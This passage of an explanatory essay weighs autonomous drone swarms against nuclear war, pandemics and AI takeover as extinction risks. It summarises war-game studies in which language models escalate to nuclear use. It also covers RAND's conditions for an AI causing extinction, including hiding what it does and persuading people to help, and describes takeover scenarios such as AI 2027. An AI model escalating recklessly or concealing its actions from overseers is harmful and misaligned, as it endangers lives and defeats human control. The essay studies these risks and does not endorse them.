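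The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 is the usual analogy. According to US regulators, a large investor's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level before recovering most of the loss within about half an hour.

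The crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's behaviour without any of them malfunctioning. But an automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange halted the fall in futures prices, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two armies have no shared authority that can stop both at once, and deaths cannot be reversed. The analogy does exaggerate the danger in one respect, because weapons have to travel. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so only missiles and weapons already close to one another could fight at close to the speed of trading programs.

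The other common analogy is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a mistake. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov's decision supports having someone who can question a warning, but it is a poor model of a flash war because only one automated system was involved and nobody was shooting. He also had several minutes and a second source of information. In a clash between drones, the shooting might end before anyone examined the evidence. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. Some people in his position would have trusted the machine,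 as the Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 did.

### Drones that could find nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows it could retaliate after any attack. A government with that assurance can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Missile submarines provide much of that assurance because they are very hard to find at sea. Maas and colleagues warn that better and cheaper naval drones could track them. An attacker might then expect to destroy all the submarines in a first strike, and a defender might launch early for fear of losing them.

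The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time to remove the threat of retaliation. Suppose a state has five at sea, and a rival's drones have a 90 per cent chance of tracking each one, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all five is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one. If the chance of tracking each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of missing at least one falls to 5 per cent. Even that is an enormous risk, because one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

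The calculation would understate the danger if one new kind of sensor exposed all the submarines together, because their chances of escape would no longer be independent. The defender also does not know the true figures. A government that overestimates its rival's drones may put more missiles on alert or let officers launch without orders from the capital, and both precautions make an accident more likely. Drones that only watch nuclear bases can cause the same fear, because a defender may think they are scouting for an attack. But better surveillance can also calm a crisis if it shows that the other side is not preparing to strike.

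The war in Ukraine has partly tested whether drone attacks could start a nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's early-warning system for nuclear missiles. In June 2025, drones that Ukraine launched from inside Russia struck bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. US officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Russia's published doctrine says it may use nuclear weapons if an attack disrupts its ability to retaliate with them, but it did not use them after either attack.

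This is evidence that drones can damage nuclear forces without causing a nuclear war. But Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the attack. Similar strikes during a crisis between the United States and Russia, or between India and Pakistan, would be much more alarming. People also planned both operations and chose the targets, whereas an autonomous weapon might hit a nuclear site that its owner wanted to avoid.

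### War games with language models

Some researchers have tested how AI behaves in a crisis by asking large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the part of governments. The results mainly apply to AI advisers. A drone that recognises tanks doesn't reason about diplomacy, so these games can't show how often drones would start a fight.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe an influential early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, one language model played all eight imaginary countries, which spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, often without a predictable pattern.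 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. This suggests that training can restrain a model. Elbaum and Panter found that users can reduce escalation too. They repeated one of the scenarios with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict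 the use of language models in national security are premature.

The results show that escalation depends heavily on how people set up a model. A careful user could therefore limit it, but another army could choose different settings or instruct its model to win at any cost. Even with the better settings, the simulated countries escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

In a more elaborate set of games, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

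In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and attacks by de-escalating only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

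Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, tests without deadlines may overstate how cautious a model would be in an emergency.

The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent that the change was unintended. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Payne's main account attributes two of these to accidents, although some of his footnotes describe them as deliberate choices. The accidents are the closest the games come to a flash war, because a machine error looks like an attack to the other side. However, Payne built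 the accidents into the game, so the results don't show how often real systems would make such errors.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a simpler method. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts and ran each prompt five times on every model, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

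The 2 per cent and 95 per cent figures differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once. His games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the difference presumably reflects the design of the games, in which an opponent kept escalating and a player could lose.

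Many of the answers also changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, since real states have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

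The main objection to all these studies is that how models act in simulations may not predict how they would act in a real crisis. Payne describes his own scenarios as deliberately artificial, with invented states and fixed conditions for victory. Deaths in such a game have no real consequences, and a model may have learned from its training data that games and stories about nuclear crises often end in nuclear war. Payne also notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model used as a real adviser would report to people who could reject its recommendation, though they might find that hard under pressure.

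Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but their game had no nuclear options. Developers have released newer models since these studies, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested. The studies are a reason to test any model carefully before a commander relies on it, but they don't provide a probability of nuclear war.

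### War games with people

Games with human players provide more direct evidence about autonomous weapons, though there have been few of them. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This was a single game with no crewed-only version for comparison, so it shows that unintended escalation is plausible but not how common it would be.

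In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used a more controlled design, varying whether the aircraft an enemy shot down had a crew. Teams that lost a drone responded less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. The drones had remote pilots, so his games tested the effect of having nobody on board, not the effect of letting software decide when to fire.

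Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump prepared air strikes in response and then called them off. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. One case can't prove that leaders show more restraint when the aircraft lost is unmanned, and they sometimes hold back after a human death too. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy did not retaliate when a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba.

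### Soldiers' lives and the risk of nuclear war

If machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers may die. Aguirre argues that even a very small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit. Suppose a war would kill d soldiers and has a chance q of leading to a nuclear war that kills N people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves all d lives but raises the chance of nuclear war by p. The expected death toll, which weights each outcome by its probability, is then:

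with soldiers: d + q × N

with machines: (q + p) × N

Autonomous weapons do more harm than good if the probability that they cause a large nuclear war, multiplied by the number of people that war would kill, is greater than the number of soldiers they save. Aguirre assumes that they would save tens of thousands of soldiers at most, and that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people within a year. If they save 50,000 soldiers and the war would kill one billion people, the threshold probability is 0.005 per cent, or one chance in 20,000.

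A commenter on his essay thought that automation could save many more lives. State-based conflicts killed about 87,000 people a year at the time, so a reduction of a quarter would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. The threshold for p then rises thirteenfold, though it remains small:

| Lives saved (d) | Deaths in a nuclear war (N) | Increase in risk that cancels the benefit (p) |
|---|---|---|
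| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 per cent |
| 50,000 | 7 billion | 0.0007 per cent |
| 650,000 | 1 billion | 0.065 per cent |
| 650,000 | 7 billion | 0.009 per cent |

Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected additional deaths would range from 500,000 to about 150 million. At the bottom of the range, the 650,000 lives saved would slightly exceed the expected deaths. The commenter thought the lower estimates were more realistic and an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic.

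The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on p being positive, and Aguirre doesn't measure p. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war less likely by even one chance in 20,000, the same calculation would become a strong argument for using them. The commenter thinks this is possible. Governments may get into more clashes when only machines are at risk, but each clash may be less likely to escalate because there are fewer deaths to avenge. If autonomous weapons doubled the number of clashes, the average chance of a clash leading to nuclear war would have to fall by more than half for the total risk to go down.

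Lin-Greenberg's games and the Iranian case support the commenter's claim that leaders respond more mildly to the loss of a machine. But Aguirre's main worry is that automated systems could escalate before any leader can respond mildly, and this evidence doesn't bear on that. In the strait example, the fight moves from a lost drone to dead sailors within minutes, and restraint over the drone makes no difference. The commenter's argument is therefore more convincing when people, rather than software, decide whether to retaliate.

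Better evidence could show which effect is larger. Historians could compare how often states lose crewed and uncrewed aircraft to hostile fire, and how they respond to each kind of loss in similar circumstances. In war games, researchers could randomly assign players crewed, remotely piloted or autonomous forces, then record how many clashes begin and how far they spread. Armies could run independently written combat systems against each other in simulation and record how often a minor incident escalates before a person could stop it. None of these methods could detect a change as small as one in 20,000, but together they could indicate whether p is more likely to be positive or negative.

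## From mass death to extinction, compared with other threats

A war that killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, nearly the population of Germany. Killing 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000. The additional 79.2 million victims would be far fewer than the first 7.92 billion, but they would probably be much harder to kill, because the attack had already missed them.

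### The last survivors

Most survivors of a worldwide drone attack would be people who live far from any launch site, have shelter and food, keep moving, or are unknown to the attacker. Turchin thinks submarines are the best existing refuge because a crew can live apart from the surface for six months or more, although underwater drones might hunt for them. He expects only a few thousand people to have protection that good.

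Remote people set a minimum number of survivors, and making the weapons more lethal does little to lower it. If a fleet can't reach 2 per cent of humanity and kills 99 per cent of everyone else, about 238 million people survive, including 160 million who were out of reach. If the attacker improves the drones until they kill 99.99 per cent of the people they can reach, about 161 million still survive. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but any unreachable share has the same effect. To kill the people out of reach, the attacker needs more range or some other weapon.

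Even without a floor, an attacker trying to leave only 4,000 people alive would use about two-thirds of its drones on the last 1 per cent of the victims, if drones search at random and succeed less often as people become scarce, as in the earlier cost example. The attacker also couldn't tell when it had finished, because a drone that finds nobody in a valley may have overlooked the people there.

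### How few people could recover

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would take at least a few thousand people to eventually revive the species. He doesn't explain the number, but it is close to what conservation biologists have found for other animals and plants. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Some geneticists think humanity's ancestors once fell to about 1,300 breeding adults and stayed near that level for more than 100,000 years, though others dispute the method.

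These figures assume one population whose members can meet and have children. A total of 4,000 people in a hundred groups on different continents might be worse off than one group of 1,000. Enough of the survivors would also need to be of childbearing age, and they would need to know how to get food without fuel, spare parts or shops. A submarine crew would start with few of these advantages.

Collapse might therefore kill the people who survive the weapons. Turchin thinks a war that destroyed technological civilisation could lead to a long decline and eventually to extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's 2025 report on AI and extinction similarly argues that a small population is much more exposed to the next natural disaster, so the danger may remain high even if enough people survive to recover.

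History gives some reason to doubt that collapse usually leads to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived, yet many of the peoples survived. The review also reports a calculation, based on how long the human genus has lasted, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending it in any year. At that rate, the natural risk over a 10,000-year recovery would be at most about 1 per cent.

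The calculation may overstate the prospects of survivors of a modern war, because early humans already knew how to live without cities and most people today don't. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that it leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The calculation is better evidence about a few million survivors in many regions than about a few thousand on one island.

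Collapse would also hurt the attacker. Once factories and power stations stopped, nobody would replace the drones that crashed or wore out. Turchin compares drones that outlast a war to landmines, which go on killing civilians for decades, and notes that drones could move in search of victims. But moving parts wear out, so a drone would probably stop working long before a buried mine did.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

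RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

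They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. The hypothesis held for nuclear war. Vermeer says that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, even if the system aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn. The world also has too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

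Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI system would have to reach another way. The report is more cautious than his article. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the team says it couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

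The team didn't think that speeding up ordinary global warming would kill everyone, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would add to it.

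Vermeer's team concluded that extinction could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios. An AI system would need four things, and its plan would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.

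The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that the team tested only the methods its members could think of, while a much more intelligent system might choose another. The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, also thinks the team started from the wrong point, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that had taken control by forcing a surrender could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

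The point about method is fair, since ruling out one way to cause extinction does little to rule out others. The Rotterdam example is weaker. Scaled to the world's population, the deaths there would number about a million, but the Dutch army was already losing when the bombs fell, and Ukraine has lost a far larger share of its people without surrendering. The example does show why a drone fleet that could kill only a small part of humanity might still matter to an AI takeover, because it could be enough to make the rest obey.

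### Would swarms pass the same tests?

RAND's study did not include drone swarms among its three routes, and it mentions drones only as a possible way to spread a pathogen. RAND's other work has the same gap. RAND (2024) assessed six global hazards for the US government: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It did not assess autonomous weapons separately. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if an enemy or an AI system hijacked millions of robots and drones in the United States, but it excludes weapons that a state builds for war. Its detailed example is an attack on two Californian ports that puts a million people nearby at risk, which is far short of extinction.

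Swarms meet RAND's test of control over physical systems more easily than its other tests, because whoever commands an armed fleet already has the means to kill. A nuclear arsenal also meets this test, but a hostile AI system planning a pandemic would first have to find laboratories and people to work in them.

The objective of killing everyone is a much harder condition to meet, because even a genocidal government wants its own supporters to survive. Turchin's scenario avoids this problem by assuming a mistaken order to attack all humans, whereas RAND's team thinks extinction requires a deliberate and sustained effort. RAND's view is more persuasive for drones, because although one mistaken order could launch the existing stockpile, somebody would then have to keep building drones and sending them after the survivors.

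Swarms also could not last without people, because drones and the AI systems that might command them still depend on human workers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments in public debates about AI risk, records one speaker's conclusion that if civilisation collapsed, such AI would die out but some people would survive.

Producing billions of today's drones in secret looks impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this may change. By its calculation, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build them quickly and in secret. Nobody can build such a drone today. Even if someone could, the drones would still have to cross oceans and get into buildings, and very small machines carry very little energy.

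### Turchin's 1 per cent

Turchin's paper is still the most direct attempt to judge whether drones alone could cause extinction. His conditions include very cheap drones, weak defences, a range of more than 1,000 kilometres (possibly using larger carriers), and a world in a cold war, a world war or widespread state failure. Very advanced AI would also have to arrive at least several years after cheap, miniaturised AI that can steer a drone. Otherwise, the advanced AI would become the greater danger first.

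Today's drones still fall well short of his conditions on price and range, although the world is more hostile than in 2018. The condition about advanced AI now looks less likely to hold. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September researchers, some of them at Anthropic, publicly acknowledged a chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years. If AI that powerful is so close, there may be little time to build tens of billions of drones first.

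Turchin gives no time period or calculation for his estimate of about 1 per cent. If four independent conditions each had a one-in-three chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 1.2 per cent. It would be about 6 per cent if each had a one-in-two chance, and 0.01 per cent if each had a one-in-ten chance. The conditions also aren't independent, because an arms race would make drones both cheaper and more numerous. Small changes in judgement can therefore change the result greatly, and his 1 per cent is too uncertain to compare closely with other estimates.

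### Four threats compared

The table compares swarms with nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover. Most entries are judgements, and those for AI takeover are especially speculative.

| | Drone swarms | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths possible | Perhaps millions; more would take far larger fleets | Hundreds of millions directly, billions with famine | Billions | Possibly everyone |
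| Spread beyond the target | Little without more drones | Fallout, and worldwide cooling if enough soot rises | Worldwide | Depends on the method |
| Self-replication | None | None | Yes | Software can copy itself |
| Cost | Grows with every death | High to develop, low per death afterwards | Low for the harm it could do | Unknown |
| Warning time | Months or years of production, then minutes | Minutes for a missile attack | Days to months | Possibly none |
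| Control after release | Good if the software works | Poor over fire, fallout and climate | Very poor | None for people |
| Likelihood of use | High for small attacks, low for huge ones | Low in any year, but armed forces are ready | Low, and few would want it | Disputed |

The most important difference is that a disease can keep spreading after the attack without further spending by the attacker, while an attacker using drones has to pay for every death. If every person with a disease infected two others, a single case could in theory lead to eight billion infections in about 32 rounds. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another.

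Natural diseases have never come close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people, and the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Engineered organisms worry biologists more. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life, because such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

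A self-copying machine would remove much of the difference between drones and disease. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats rapidly self-replicating machines as possible in principle, since living things already replicate rapidly. Nobody has built one that can survive and multiply in the wild, and such a machine would be more like an invasive species than like the drones armies buy today.

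### Nuclear winter and its critics

A large nuclear war might kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. In the usual account, burning cities send soot above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for several years, so the land cools and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. In their model of the larger war, the weapons kill about 360 million people directly, and roughly 15 people starve for each of those deaths. More than two billion people would still survive. Drone attacks would not multiply deaths in this way unless they destroyed something that many people depend on.

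Critics mainly dispute how much soot would rise high enough. A team led by Jon Reisner at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects on the climate. The size of the war also matters, and the five-billion estimate assumes about 4,400 warheads, while the largest of four scenarios in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) has 2,000. The Academies found that some earlier studies had assumed countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely.

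The Academies did no modelling of their own and left out radioactive fallout. They concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets. Scientists know too little about what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear attack a credible option, but accepts that their criticisms can be sound. An employer's interests are a reason to check a model carefully, but they can't settle how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects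 of nuclear war.

### What experts and forecasters think

The most useful forecasts separate a catastrophe from extinction. In a 2022 tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the chances of both before 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. These are the median answers:

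| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The experts thought nuclear war was about 15 times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone, and the superforecasters thought it was 54 times more likely. The gap was smaller for AI in both groups, presumably because a hostile system could keep looking for survivors. Drones without such a system controlling them seem closer to nuclear war in this respect. Turchin's 1 per cent estimate would make drones more likely to cause extinction than the nuclear experts thought nuclear war was. That is hard to believe, because nuclear weapons can already kill hundreds of millions of people and drones can't.

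Other estimates are higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord's definition also covers a permanent collapse that some people survive. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's figure for pandemics is too high. Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2024. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

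Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war also vary. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on what people might eat after such a disaster, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. If that stayed constant, the chance over thirty years would be about 26 per cent.

These numbers show what informed people believe and how much they disagree. They can't be calculated the way an accident rate is, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The tournament took place before the rapid advances in AI of the past few years, and its participants might answer differently now.

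### Weapons that people would be willing to use

A contagious disease is hard to control and may kill the attacker's own people. Turchin expects great powers to rely less on biological weapons for that reason, even though these may be much cheaper than drones. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that even capable governments avoid biological weapons because they can't protect themselves. But several leading states had large biological weapons programmes in the past, and an attacker with a vaccine might feel safe.

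Drones could give an attacker much more control than a pandemic or a nuclear war would, so someone who would never start either might use a swarm. A weapon that kills a million people and has a 1 per cent chance of use in a given year causes 10,000 expected deaths a year. So does a weapon that kills a billion people and has a one in 100,000 chance of use. The two are equally dangerous by this measure, but only the second could bring humanity anywhere near extinction.

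Control over autonomous weapons makes massacre more likely but extinction less likely, unless that control fails or passes to a person or AI system whose goal is to leave no survivors. Anyone trying to reduce expected deaths has good reason to take swarms seriously, while someone concerned only with extinction would probably put disease and advanced AI first. Axios similarly describes the main fears about AI as people using it to make biological, chemical or other weapons, or losing control of it altogether.

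### Drones in a wider catastrophe

Turchin's more likely scenario is a third world war in which drones are one weapon among several. He expects nuclear weapons to destroy cities and bunkers, and disease to reach people in remote places. Drones would attack the people in between, who are scattered or lightly protected. Martin likewise groups autonomous weapons with new nuclear and biological weapons under war between people, and treats AI takeover separately.

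If several weapons are combined, no single one has to kill nearly everyone. RAND's report notes that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving centres of population. Suppose nuclear war and famine leave three billion people alive, disease kills 90 per cent of them and drones kill 90 per cent of the rest. That would leave 30 million survivors, which is less than half of 1 per cent of humanity but thousands of times more than the smallest group that might recover.

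The real number of survivors could be higher, because many of the people who survived one of the three dangers would also survive the others. People on a distant island with its own food may escape fallout, infection and drones. The number could also be lower if protection against one danger exposed people to another. Families who avoid infection by hiding in small, isolated groups have few neighbours to help them against an armed machine.

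An attacker trying to kill everyone could use drones against communities that a disease had missed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a fictional case in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and everyone dies. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), disease kills most people and drones kill the few survivors. Drones have a plausible role in extinction in both scenarios, but both assume an AI system that no longer needs people and can do nearly anything else it wants. Such a system would probably find another way to kill everyone if it didn't have drones.

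*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which humans are responsible for the deaths. During a worldwide conflict with governments, a robotics company secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff, then releases the pathogen from drones. Negotiations fail, and most humans die over the following months. The drones only deliver the pathogen that kills people, and even in this scenario the vaccinated employees survive.

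In a more ordinary war, drones could do most harm by making other disasters harder to survive. After a nuclear exchange, countries with food would have to ship it to countries without, and people would have to repair ports, power lines and water systems. Drones that kept attacking ships, lorries and repair crews could turn a shortage into a famine and indirectly kill many people. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks several disasters together are a more realistic danger than any one alone, but he still thinks total extinction would be very hard for them to cause. Turchin also sees a possible benefit, since governments could use military robots to find people preparing a biological attack, or to work in places too contaminated for human crews.

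## Limits built into the weapons

A different design could reduce some of the danger from an armed fleet. Turchin thought a few simple restrictions would make autonomous drones much safer, such as instructions to switch off after ten hours, to stay inside a defined area, and not to attack women and children. Engineers could also fit locks, a recall signal or sensors that can't detect people. Or they could give up full autonomy and have a person approve every attack.

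### A person for every attack

Human authorisation requires a person to approve each attack before it happens. This requirement makes the number of people a fleet can kill depend once again on how many people take part and how long they work.

If 1,000 operators each need one minute to approve an attack, they can approve 600,000 attacks in ten hours. Approving eight billion would take them about 15 years without a break. Many attacks also fail. Ukrainian figures suggest that each death takes 7 to 25 drones, and at that rate 600,000 approvals would lead to roughly 24,000 to 86,000 deaths.

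A large state could use more operators. With 100,000 of them, approving eight billion attacks would take 56 days of continuous work, so time alone doesn't rule out extinction. It would be harder to find 100,000 people willing to approve the killing of everyone, including their own families.

Genocide requires far fewer operators. A thousand operators working ten hours a day could approve enough attacks to kill 500,000 people, the low estimate of the death toll in the Rwandan genocide, in six to 21 days. The history of mass killing suggests that a determined regime could find 1,000 people willing to do this, so requiring human authorisation would stop only a leader who couldn't find that many.

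It also protects against faults and flash wars. A software error might classify every man in a city as a fighter, but the drones would not attack until operators had approved the targets one by one, and somebody would probably notice the error. This protection depends on operators having time to check each target and being willing to doubt the machine. It also depends on how much one approval covers, because if an operator can approve a whole district or a thousand drones at once, the number of operators no longer limits how many people the drones can kill.

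### Approval in twenty seconds

The best-known evidence of hasty approval comes from Gaza, where software helped propose targets and people ordered the strikes. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarises what unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told reporters. They said that the Lavender system at one point listed up to 37,000 people and that the army knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. They also said that officers spent seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

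The 20-second figure is one source's account of their own practice, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), but a later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to officers in general. In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, an officer describes approving dozens of targets a day and adding only "a stamp of approval". The army replied that its analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify the officers' accounts.

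If the accounts are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, and ten officers in less than a day. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. A review that caught eight in ten of those errors would have left 740, and one that caught one in ten would have left 3,330. The officers also said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, so a single approval could permit many deaths.

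Shorter reviews change the arithmetic as follows:

| Time per approval | Attacks that 1,000 operators can approve in ten hours | Continuous work needed to approve eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 600,000 | 15 years |
| 20 seconds | 1.8 million | 5 years |
| 3.6 seconds | 10 million | 11 months |

The last row corresponds to 1,000 decisions an hour. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) describes that pace as a mantra of American targeting but doesn't suggest that one person could sustain it.

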